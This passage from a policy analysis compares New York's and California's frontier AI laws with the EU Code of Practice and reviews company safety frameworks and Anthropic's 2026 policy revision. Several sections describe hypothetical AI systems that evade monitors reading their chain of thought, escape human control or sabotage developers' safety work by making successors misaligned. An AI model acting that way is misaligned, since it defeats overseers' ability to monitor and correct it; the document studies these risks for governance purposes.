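Governor Hochul objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity" and signed it only after the legislature agreed to rewrite it. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, report that technology companies had lobbied aggressively for a softer law. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the March 2026 amendments removed the prohibition on deployment and replaced the old protocol with California's framework.

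Hochul's objection had some merit, because the bill did not define an "unreasonable" risk, so a developer could not have been sure in advance whether a release was lawful. But her remedy, frameworks with "standardized criteria", standardised only the list of topics. Two companies can now cover all ten topics and promise very different levels of safety, and the rule that might have stopped the more reckless one from releasing a dangerous model is gone.

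### How far the two laws compel planning

The best argument that these laws compel planning for superintelligence starts with their definition of a framework. A developer must have protocols to "mitigate" catastrophic risks, including models that evade control during development. A company that has announced a target date for an automated AI researcher knows that its current safeguards may not work on that system. If its framework covered only today's models, a regulator could argue that the company had failed to describe how it manages a risk it foresees, and perhaps that the document misled the public. The argument is stronger in New York, where the description must be "in detail". A company must also keep any commitment its framework makes about a future model, unless it changes the framework and publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

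The argument that the laws do not compel planning for superintelligence relies on their text and history. The framework applies to the developer's "frontier models", which both laws define by training that has already happened. Higher thresholds and update triggers are optional. The legislatures dropped proposed wording that would have set a standard for safeguards, fixed a deadline for the protocol or prohibited a dangerous release. Courts often treat such deletions as evidence that lawmakers did not intend the result, so a judge would probably hesitate to read those requirements into the words "approaches" or "handles".

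The stronger case is that the laws do not compel planning for superintelligence. Both require a developer to explain how it would recognise a dangerous capability and respond to it, which goes beyond recording current practice. But they let the developer choose which future capabilities to name, and do not require it to have safeguards ready for any of them. If OpenAI begins using an automated AI researcher in March 2028, it could comply in both states by describing how it tests and monitors that system, even if no earlier version of its framework mentioned one.

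## How the EU Code asks for forecasts and safeguards for higher risk levels

The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to look further ahead than the American laws do. For each of the main severe risks, a company that signs the safety chapter must define at least one level of dangerous capability that its model has not reached, outline the safeguards that level would need, and estimate when it will have a model beyond its present level. But these duties appear only in the Code, which is voluntary, and a company can meet them without considering superintelligence.

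### A binding Act and a voluntary Code

Article 55 of the AI Act binds every provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, whether or not it signs the Code. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, providers' four main duties under the article are to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep their models secure. None of these duties mentions risk tiers or forecasts.

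The Code sets out one way to meet the four duties. CSET says signatories gain a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company following the Code complies with the Act. But the safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". In practice, signing makes supervision simpler because officials will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

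The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, is not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. The safety chapter is relevant only to companies whose models carry systemic risk, so it probably has little effect on many of the smaller signatories.

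A company that does not sign the Code must show "other adequate means" of complying with the Act. It must report its safety measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and explain how they satisfy the law. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. The company can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. Meta could therefore decline to make forecasts and argue that its other measures satisfied Article 55, although a gap analysis would reveal the omission.

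The Commission also allows signatories to withdraw at any time. Those that withdrew would still have to comply with Article 55 but would no longer be committed to forecasting. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new version, so a stronger forecasting clause would apply only to companies that accepted it.

A signatory must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

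### Risk tiers and their safeguards

Commitment 1 of the safety chapter requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, and the glossary defines "state-of-the-art" as going beyond the best practice that providers already accept. The framework must describe "implemented and planned" measures for managing systemic risk. The ten topics in the California and New York laws do not include a general duty to describe planned measures.

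The Code then requires companies to define systemic risk tiers in advance. These are levels of capability that a company uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a level that "has not been reached by the model". Companies must use tiers for the four risks that every signatory must consider, including loss of control. For any other systemic risk, a company may use different criteria if tiers would not suit that risk.

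For every tier, including the one its models have not reached, the company must describe at a high level the safeguards it "would need to implement" once a model reaches that tier. The American laws do not require companies to include an unreached tier or to describe safeguards for it.

The Code also prevents signatories from ignoring loss of control. Meta's framework omitted that risk entirely when the Code came out, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary by Henry Papadatos, who had given feedback on the Code's drafts.

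Companies still decide where the tiers lie and how much risk is acceptable. Papadatos contrasts this with aviation, where the US regulator requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours. He accepts that regulators would struggle to set comparable limits for every AI risk while the methods for measuring them are so immature. A signatory may revise its framework, but it must record how and why it made the change and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. CSET sees an advantage in fixing the tiers beforehand, but it slightly overstates this advantage when it says that a company then cannot adjust its tolerance for risk just before a release.

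### The estimate of when a model will pass the present tier

Under Measure 1.1(2)(c), a signatory must estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it "reasonably" foresees having a model that "exceeds the highest systemic risk tier already reached" by any of its existing models. It must also justify the estimate and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind it.

The company can express the estimate as a range of dates or as a probability distribution, which gives the chance of passing the tier by each date. The Code offers these as options, so a single date with an honest account of its uncertainty might also be enough. The Code doesn't limit how wide the range can be, so "between 2027 and 2045" would count as an estimate, though the company might struggle to argue that so vague a forecast belonged in a state-of-the-art framework.

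The phrase "any of their existing models" matters because a company's best model may be unreleased. If its public models are at the first tier and an unreleased model is at the second, the clause as worded requires the company to forecast when it will go beyond the second tier.

The Code requires a company to estimate only when it will pass its present risk tier, even if it has defined several higher ones. For example, if OpenAI's planned automated researcher would take it past its present loss-of-control tier, OpenAI could hardly leave the March 2028 target out of its reasoning. But if OpenAI expected to pass that tier much earlier, with a less capable model, it could give its estimate without mentioning the automated researcher.

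The Code asks signatories to use "best efforts" to gather information for these estimates after they release a model. But a wrong forecast does not in itself breach the Code. The recitals say that the AI Office will treat information about future developments as subject to change. This is sensible, because a company that feared punishment for every wrong date would have a reason to give the vaguest estimate it could defend.

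### An example with three tiers for loss of control

The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is a template that shows how a company might write these entries. It includes a loss-of-control tier for models that can automate AI research. A model reaches this tier if it succeeds half the time on realistic machine-learning projects that take an expert at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles the speed of machine-learning researchers.

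Suppose a signatory adopts the eight-hour test as its first tier. It sets a second tier at projects that take an expert one month and a third at projects that take six months. In December 2026, its best model has just reached the second tier. Its entry for the third might look like this:

| Part of the entry | What the company might write | What the Code requires |
|---|---|---|
| Tier | The model completes half of realistic machine-learning projects that take an expert six months. | A measurable level defined by capability |
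| Safeguards | A separate system monitors everything the model does. People approve each large training run. Outside experts review the safety case. | A high-level description |
| Estimate | A 10% chance by July 2027, 50% by March 2028 and 90% by the end of 2030. | An estimate, which may be a date range or a probability distribution |
| Justification | The length of project that our models can complete has doubled about every six months. | Reasons for the estimate |
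| Assumptions and uncertainties | We assume that our computing power keeps growing. Our tests may be easier than real research. | Both |

The middle date follows from the company's assumed trend, in which project length doubles every six months. Going from one-month to six-month projects takes about 2.6 doublings, or between 15 and 16 months, which leads from December 2026 to March 2028. The AI Office could check this reasoning, ask for the test results behind the trend, and see how much the date would change if the doubling time were four months.

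The company's entry could still fall short of a plan, because the company need not say when the monitoring system will be ready, whether anyone has shown that such a system would work on a model this capable, or what research remains. The Code lists the description of the safeguards and the estimate for the model as separate items, and no clause requires the company to compare them. The company could expect the model in March 2028 and the monitoring system in 2030 without having to point out the gap.

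The entry may also stop at the third tier. The company doesn't have to define a fourth tier for a model that designs its own successor, or outline safeguards for superintelligence. But once a model reaches the third tier, the company must define a fourth, because there must always be a tier that the model has not reached. It must then outline safeguards for the fourth tier and estimate when a model will pass the third. The Code could eventually lead a company, one tier at a time, to plan for superintelligence.

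METR's template goes further by tying safeguards to events. Before using a model at the AI research tier internally, a company must have a safety case that the model will not sabotage the company or trigger an unsafe acceleration in AI capabilities. A governance board and an outside organisation should approve the case. The template's stated reason for estimating dates is "to help deploy appropriate mitigations in time".

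METR suggested these additions and warns that the safeguards may not be sufficient for their tiers. In a November 2025 revision that also covers California's SB 53, METR adds that it does not consider the document state of the art. The Code requires a state-of-the-art framework, so a company that only filled in the blanks might not comply.

### How often companies must look again

A signatory must keep its framework, including its estimates, up to date. It must assess the framework at least every 12 months after placing a model on the market, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is inadequate or soon will be. One such ground is that safeguards "are likely to become materially less effective". OpenAI's growing difficulty in relying on its models' written reasoning is the kind of change that should prompt an early assessment.

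Each assessment must consider how the company expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. This is a real but short planning horizon, and whether it is long enough depends on the pace of progress. In the example, with a doubling time of six months, project length would grow from one month to four months in a year, still below the company's third tier. If AI systems sped up research enough to cut the doubling time to two months, project length would grow to more than five years over the same period, and the model would pass the third tier long before the yearly assessment.

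The early triggers are therefore more important than the yearly deadline. The lighter tests that signatories run during a model's life can help activate these triggers. METR's template includes a test at every doubling of effective computing power, which also counts efficiency improvements, and others before a company gives a model new tools or uses it for significant internal operations. A company that follows a schedule like this should notice a sudden acceleration, but it would still need to have the safeguards ready.

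Signatories must also include a forecast in the Model Report, which they send to the AI Office about each model before release. The forecast must outline the methods and resources the company plans to use to improve the model over the next six months, including any help from other AI systems. It must also describe how more advanced models may differ in their capabilities and tendencies, and any new safeguards the company intends to use for them. The company must normally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market.

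Officials may learn more about recursive self-improvement from the six-month outlook than from the tier estimate. A company that planned to hand much of its research to AI agents over the next six months would have to outline that plan beforehand. The Model Report must also cover developments that materially change the systemic risks, and one of the Code's examples is a model whose chain of thought has become harder for people to read. The American laws require neither a six-month outlook nor an account of such changes.

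### Pooling forecasts between companies

The Code allows signatories to base their estimates partly on forecasts they produce together. The Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, discussed this idea on 27 March 2026. The meeting covered a questionnaire that companies would answer twice a year and a possible role for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions.

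A pooled forecast could correct for one company's optimism or for weaknesses in its tests. It would also give the AI Office a view of the whole industry, which the Office may need. In a July 2025 statement calling on the Commission to do more, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs warned that nobody at the Office had the job of tracking frontier AI and working out what it meant for the Office's work. They recommended a foresight unit with strong technical staff.

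Companies have reasons for caution, however. An honest forecast of when a model will reach a given capability reveals something about its developer's research and computing power, and a competitor might work out which company gave it even if only an average were published. Companies also define their tiers differently. One may define loss of control by the length of research projects a model can complete, while another uses the model's ability to evade monitoring, so averaging their dates would combine forecasts of different capabilities.

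Common tiers would help, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Risk Tiers* argues for a more standardised approach that would allow better comparison and aggregation while leaving room for innovation. The initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to start work on a standard, but says a complete one will need more work. Until then, every company could answer a questionnaire about the same capability, whatever tiers its own framework uses.

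Even a well-designed average of companies' forecasts could mislead. If three companies expected to build an automated researcher in 2027, 2029 and 2031, the average would be 2029. But the danger may begin when the first company succeeds, so a government that prepared for 2029 could be two years late. The questionnaire's results would need to include the earliest credible dates as well as the typical ones.

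CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that at the taskforce's meeting on 17 July 2026, the AI Office presented ways to learn about risks from how people use released models. Participants also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company go further than it otherwise would because a competitor has already deployed a potentially unsafe system. CADE's summary does not mention pooled forecasts.

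The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) gives detailed advice on a different part of the chapter, the commitment on who inside a company manages systemic risk, and includes a checklist. Similar advice on timeline estimates could settle how precise they must be and whether a company should compare them with the date it expects its safeguards to be ready.

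### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

The AI Office receives far more information than the public does.

| Document | What the AI Office receives | What the company must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, with its tiers, safeguards and estimates | The full text within five business days of the company approving it | A summary, if and as far as publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks |
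| Model Report, with its six-month outlook | The full text by the time of release, except for anything that national security law requires the company to remove | A summary on the same condition, including the main results and safeguards |
| Detailed records of tests, safeguards and important decisions | The records, on request | Nothing |

A company acting in good faith may take up to 15 business days longer to send a Model Report, provided it sends an interim version without delay. It may remove sensitive commercial information from the published summaries, along with details that would weaken its safeguards if published.

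Papadatos says companies "must publish" the framework summaries and welcomes this. CSET puts more weight on the condition for publication and criticises the chapter for reducing public scrutiny. CSET's reading is closer to the text, because a company does not have to publish a summary if its models are no riskier than certain existing ones, and even a company at the frontier can argue that publication is unnecessary.

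The Code also doesn't list what a framework summary must contain, so a company could publish its tiers and share its estimates only with the AI Office. California and New York require developers to publish the framework itself, with any redactions, but don't require it to contain a forecast. A company that signs the Code and operates in California could write one document to meet both sets of requirements and publish the estimates voluntarily. If it keeps them confidential, outsiders can't compare its forecast with its public statements about superintelligence, or check years later whether the forecast was accurate.

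This secrecy may lead a company to give the AI Office a more candid date, because its competitors and investors will not see it. But the AI Office then has to do all the checking, and the drafters doubted that it had enough staff to follow developments at the frontier.

### How close the Code comes to requiring a plan

The Code requires a company to address systems it has not built. This is its clearest advance on the American laws, which leave higher thresholds to the developer. But the company only has to address systems one tier beyond its present models, and it decides how far away that tier is. A company that sets its tiers close together will always be planning for its next product, though safeguards for a very distant tier will probably be vague.

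The Code less clearly covers models that a company never releases. Papadatos argues that models built only for internal research fall outside it, because the AI Act regulates models placed on the EU market. The chapter's wording suggests wider coverage, since a framework must take into account the models that a signatory is "developing" or "using". The Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes, also treat all later development from the same large training run as part of one model's lifecycle. The duties would therefore apply if a company made its automated researcher by further training a model it already sold in Europe. If it trained the researcher separately and kept it in-house, Papadatos's objection would be much stronger. The estimate might still have to cover that system, because the clause refers to when a company will "have" a model, whether or not the company sells it.

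Signatories must also describe the safeguards that a higher tier would need, which no American law requires. The description can be high-level, so it may be only a few words long and refer to a technique that nobody has yet made work. A company that wrote "reliable automated oversight of AI researchers" would be telling the AI Office what it hopes to have without showing that it could build it.

The Code requires signatories to forecast the danger but not to schedule the safeguards. However, a signatory that finds the systemic risks unacceptable, or can foresee that they soon will be, must act before it proceeds. This works as a deadline tied to an event, and neither California nor New York has an equivalent. But it gives companies little reason to start work early, because they can wait until their models approach the tier. By then a company may have spent billions on the next model, and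 pausing would be very expensive. A marginal-risk clause could also let it go ahead because a competitor had. The AI Office told the taskforce that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

The AI Office does not approve frameworks before they take effect, and each company confirms its own through internal procedures. But the Code gives officials stronger grounds for objecting to a weak plan than the American list of topics does. Tiers and safeguards must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, and signatories agree to interpret the whole chapter in light of that purpose. If a company's highest tier were plainly too low, or its only safeguard for an automated researcher were a method it had already admitted was failing, the AI Office could say that the framework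 did not meet the Code. The company could not answer, as it might in California, that the law required only a description of its approach.

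## What companies have published under these rules

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a new document to satisfy the laws and kept an older, voluntary safety policy. SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes under the law, but this duty doesn't extend to promises that appear only in a voluntary policy. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk may still cover those promises.

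### Legal documents and voluntary policies

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). This plan, called the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers the company's statutory duties. Anthropic also still has a voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose latest version took effect on 8 July. That policy deals with dangers "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", a much higher threshold than the 50 deaths in California's definition.

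OpenAI followed on 28 May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves both as the company's California framework and as the public summary of the longer framework that the EU Code requires. OpenAI describes the document's purpose as meeting "baseline legal requirements" and documenting "current technical and organizational processes", so it evidently reads the laws mainly as requiring documentation. OpenAI (2026) said the same day that its voluntary Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond the law.

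The legal documents cover more kinds of risk than the voluntary ones. Anthropic's voluntary thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic says in an overview of its voluntary commitments that its compliance framework also assesses cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company's legal document adds harmful manipulation and a broader category of loss of control, which it defines by combining the EU Code's wording with California's list of crimes. The risks that lawmakers list evidently influence what companies write about.

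But having two documents also lets a company keep its more ambitious promises out of the legally binding one. The boundary between them is not entirely clear at OpenAI. It writes that its two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices", and in the legal framework it refers readers to the voluntary one for details of who makes decisions. A regulator could argue that those details are part of the legal framework too.

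### Automated research and loss of control

OpenAI's legal document sets out three tiers for loss of control. A Tier 1 model can complete complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and it deceives people only in narrow situations that testers have set up. A Tier 2 model roughly matches an expert on long projects and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its chain of thought. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods. Monitoring cannot reliably reveal whether the model is evading human control.

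Tier 3 comes close to superintelligence, so OpenAI has described something like the system that critics want a plan for, and has done so in a document written for regulators. But it sets no particular safeguards for the tier. In a single passage on mitigations that covers every risk at every level, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" and rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The passage doesn't explain what would be appropriate for a model that can, by definition, defeat the monitoring OpenAI has relied on most. The document also doesn't estimate when a model might reach any tier. OpenAI may have given the EU's AI Office an estimate privately, because the Code requires one in the full framework but not in the public summary.

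In a later policy statement, OpenAI promises to "slow or stop the development or deployment of systems we cannot sufficiently safeguard" and says its Preparedness Framework requires this. The statement also describes new safeguards for Astra, including monitoring of everything the model does and a mandatory alignment test before wider internal use. These measures are specific, and the test must come before a defined step, but they apply to a model OpenAI had already built.

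A company could name safeguards for a more dangerous model. METR's template framework includes a tier for models able to sabotage a developer's safety work, for instance by making their successors misaligned without anyone noticing. Before using such a model internally, a developer following the template must limit the model's permissions, require human oversight of high-stakes decisions and regularly search code and training data for signs of sabotage. It must also disclose publicly that a model has reached the tier, even if it never releases the model. OpenAI could adopt a similar list for its own tiers. It might still misjudge whether the measures were enough, but outsiders could examine them.

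Anthropic says more than OpenAI about automated research. A model meets Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, automated research is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

"Doubling" here is more demanding than it sounds, because it means fitting two normal years of progress into one. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the effective scale of training grows ninefold a year. At twice the speed, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily have this effect.

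For models beyond the threshold, Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical AI development work, test its models' alignment systematically, and complete unconventional research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. It also promises regular Risk Reports with outside review. These commitments are the closest either company's framework comes to a plan for recursive self-improvement. But Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced" and cannot yet say in great detail which tests or safeguards will be necessary.

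Anthropic's policy also requires more than the American laws do for models used only in-house. It commits the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that such a model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed.

Two outside assessments also cover Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and the table draws on them for those three companies. One is the *AI Safety Index* of July 2026. The other, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), was written for the non-profit SaferAI and examines twelve companies' frameworks.

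| Company and document | Systems not yet built? | Named safeguards? | Date or event for safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, voluntary policy | Yes: models able to "fully substitute" for its researchers | Partly: logging, alignment tests and security research, but no "guarantees" | Only in certain competitive situations, when it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" |
| OpenAI, legal framework | Yes: models "superior to the most expert humans" | No: "appropriate safety mitigations" for every tier | Partly: a model with unacceptable risk "is not deployed"; no date for any tier |
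| Google DeepMind | Partly: covers automated machine-learning research and models that might scheme to reach a goal | Partly: monitoring commitments, but safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Weakened: the Future of Life Institute judges that the company has "effectively voided" earlier pause commitments |
| Meta | Partly: has "loss-of-control provisions" | Unclear: reviewers found its "thresholds undisclosed" | Weakened: has "backslid on pause commitments" |
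| xAI | Partly: discusses loss of control, but its evaluations include "no AI R&D data" | Barely: Stelling and colleagues gave it the lowest of twelve scores for mitigations | No: "no procedure connects threshold breaches to deployment decisions" |

### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic's earlier policy matched each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. The company would pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, points out that there was always an exception. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was close to causing a global catastrophe. The next version widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds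 without equivalent safeguards.

The earlier policy also contained something close to a deadline. Anthropic had committed to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped this commitment in March 2025, explaining that dangerous capabilities do not naturally arrive in discrete levels.

In early 2026, Anthropic's policy still included a threshold for models able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing it would have obliged the company to write an "affirmative case" showing how it had dealt with the most pressing misalignment risks. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 of the policy, which removed the threshold,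 the duty to write the case and the pledge to pause.

| Subject | Before 24 February 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if safeguards are not ready for the next level | Delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Future safeguards | Set for two levels beyond current capabilities, though the higher ones were never clearly defined | Set for the next level only |
| Automated research | A threshold at the level of a junior researcher and a higher one for a dramatic speed-up in progress | Only the higher threshold |
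| Protection of models from theft by states | Required at higher levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Goals for safety work | Broad standards for later levels | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap of specific goals, which are not "hard commitments" |
| Reporting | Reports on individual models | A Risk Report every three to six months on overall risk, including some internal models |

The timing raises the suspicion that Anthropic moved a threshold its models were about to reach. In the company's favour, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for the model to reach the threshold, and it kept all its existing safeguards. But a model that can do a junior researcher's job no longer triggers any of the policy's measures for automated research.

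#### The published reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while the others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that one executive saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". According to Williams and Freund's account of the company's reasoning, the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. For safeguards against more advanced systems, the company now considers a specific list of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to say what a developer should be able to demonstrate.

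The argument about competitors is a serious reason for a company not to promise to stop alone, but a much weaker reason not to plan, because working out what safeguards a future system will need doesn't require slowing down. Anthropic has sketched what safety would require in its recommended standards for the whole industry, which include a "strong argument" that AI systems doing much of a company's research have not acquired dangerous goals. However, it has declined to promise to meet those standards unless other companies do.

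The new commitments on delay also have a large gap. If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay until it has made the case for safety or lost the lead. If all its competitors at the frontier have strong safeguards, it will also delay to match them. Neither promise applies if a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is the kind of race the company says it fears. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

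#### Whether the new policy is better

Williams and Freund at first viewed the revision negatively but came to see it more favourably. They argue that Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the pledge and paused, at the risk of falling behind. It could have kept the pledge and relied on the exception, which would have encouraged it to understate the additional risk from its own models. Or it could have openly dropped the pledge and offered more transparency instead. They prefer the last option because they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep, and they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

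Judging by the concerns Williams and Freund list, a better version of that option was for Anthropic to make unconditional but relatively undemanding promises, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability. They also note that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. If the problem is that companies cannot act alone, they argue, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law that would make developers answer to a government agency with power to act on their test results.

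The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were harsher, and one judged that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Williams and Freund had feared that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The institute reports weaker pause pledges at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic cannot have caused all of this, because Stelling and colleagues had already found several companies measuring their risk against competitors' in 2025.

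Under the Roadmap, Anthropic had by 2 April launched its planned security research projects and finished an internal report on how changing its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. It replaced the goal for security research with more detailed ones. It also clarified or revised its definition of automated research in April and July. Since July, the acceleration test has not counted a speed-up that merely offsets a slowdown elsewhere. If the growth of computing power slowed just as AI systems took over much of the research, the overall pace of progress might stay the same and the test would not be met, although the test for replacing researchers still might be. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold, which it intends to mark the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, "has proven difficult to operationalize".

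#### What the law would have prevented

When Anthropic published its SB 53 framework in December 2025, it praised the law for ensuring that companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" (Wu, 2025, *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law*). Two months later, the company gave up its best-known safety commitment and published the new text, a summary of the changes and its reasons.

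SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from removing its pledge to pause. The pledge was in the company's voluntary policy, which it treats as separate from its legal framework. If the pledge had been in the legal framework, Anthropic could still have removed it by publishing the revised version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require anyone to approve the justification. A company that expects to miss its own safety standard can therefore remain compliant by lowering the standard first, as long as it publishes the change and a justification.

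The rule is still somewhat useful. If a company had to keep its promise until it published a change, it could not secretly break the promise and announce a new policy afterwards. Publication also gives employees, journalists and legislators a chance to object. But a plan for superintelligence would be hardest to follow when competition was most intense and the safeguards most expensive, and the company would then have the most reason to rewrite it. The EU Code offers a little more protection, since the AI Office can object that the new safeguards are not "appropriate".

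xAI offers a smaller example. Stelling and colleagues note that a draft of its framework included specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. Its Grok 4 model had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

### How outside studies score the frameworks

SaferAI's study is the more detailed of the two assessments. The researchers took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They scored every framework on each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". One researcher gave the initial scores for the first three headings, another did so for governance, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

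Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new discoveries. The exception is risk analysis, where even such a company would have scored only 28%.

In the study's most relevant finding, the researchers call safeguards against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped". Companies typically describe "open research directions" instead of measures they could apply, and they tend to promise to develop mitigations later. The American laws allow both weaknesses.

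| Company | SaferAI: overall | SaferAI: risk treatment | AI Safety Index: safety frameworks | AI Safety Index: existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | C | D |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | C- | F |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | D | F |

SaferAI's scores need careful reading because they measure young companies against industries with decades of experience. SaferAI also checks whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good, so a company could score well for having a threshold even if it was dangerously high. SaferAI discloses that it helped G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, write the framework that came third. It scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, so its figures do not reflect the 2026 revision.

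The *AI Safety Index* uses a broader method, in which reviewers considered 37 indicators across six areas, with evidence up to 3 June 2026, and decided how much weight to give each one. They gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework but a D+ for existential safety, and Meta a C- and an F. In their judgement, a company can write a comparatively good framework without having a credible strategy for controlling much more capable systems.

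Companies have said little publicly in reply. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalises developers of open models. It argued that its customers can add the safety controls they need, and that a handful of firms deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. This is a reasonable point about how customers use today's models, but it leaves open how anyone would control a superintelligence whose weights were public. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the institute's survey, while the other four companies did not.

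### Before and after SB 53 took effect

There is little sign that SB 53 has led more companies to publish frameworks. SaferAI found twelve companies with frameworks in 2025, before the law took effect. In mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute found frameworks at five of the nine companies it assessed, and all five were among SaferAI's twelve. The other four, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, still had not published one. Mistral has signed the EU Code, so it may have a framework that only the AI Office has seen.

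The frameworks now cover more topics, but much of this growth came before the law. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers added sections on harmful manipulation, misalignment and models that copy themselves during 2025. They may have been preparing for SB 53 and the EU Code, or responding to what their models could do. Meta's framework offers stronger evidence of the law's influence. It did not cover loss of control in mid-2025, but a year later the institute credited it with provisions on the subject. Meta has refused to sign the EU Code, but California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading control, so SB 53 is a plausible cause.

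Companies' frameworks have become more detailed but no stricter. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but it concluded that the frameworks have "weak teeth". They rarely set numerical thresholds, and they leave company leaders wide discretion. At OpenAI, for example, leadership can override the internal group that advises on safety.

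The Risk Reports in Anthropic's revision make public much of what companies must otherwise give officials in confidence, since Williams and Freund find their contents broadly consistent with SB 53's quarterly summaries and the EU's Model Reports. But the revision also weakened the company's commitments about what it would do with that information.

Companies' publications remain weak on internal use, the topic most relevant to an automated researcher. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how its outside testing related to internal deployment, and it disclosed that this testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". SB 53 does not forbid this order. OpenAI disputes a separate accusation, reported by Fortune (2026), that it broke the law when it released a coding model.

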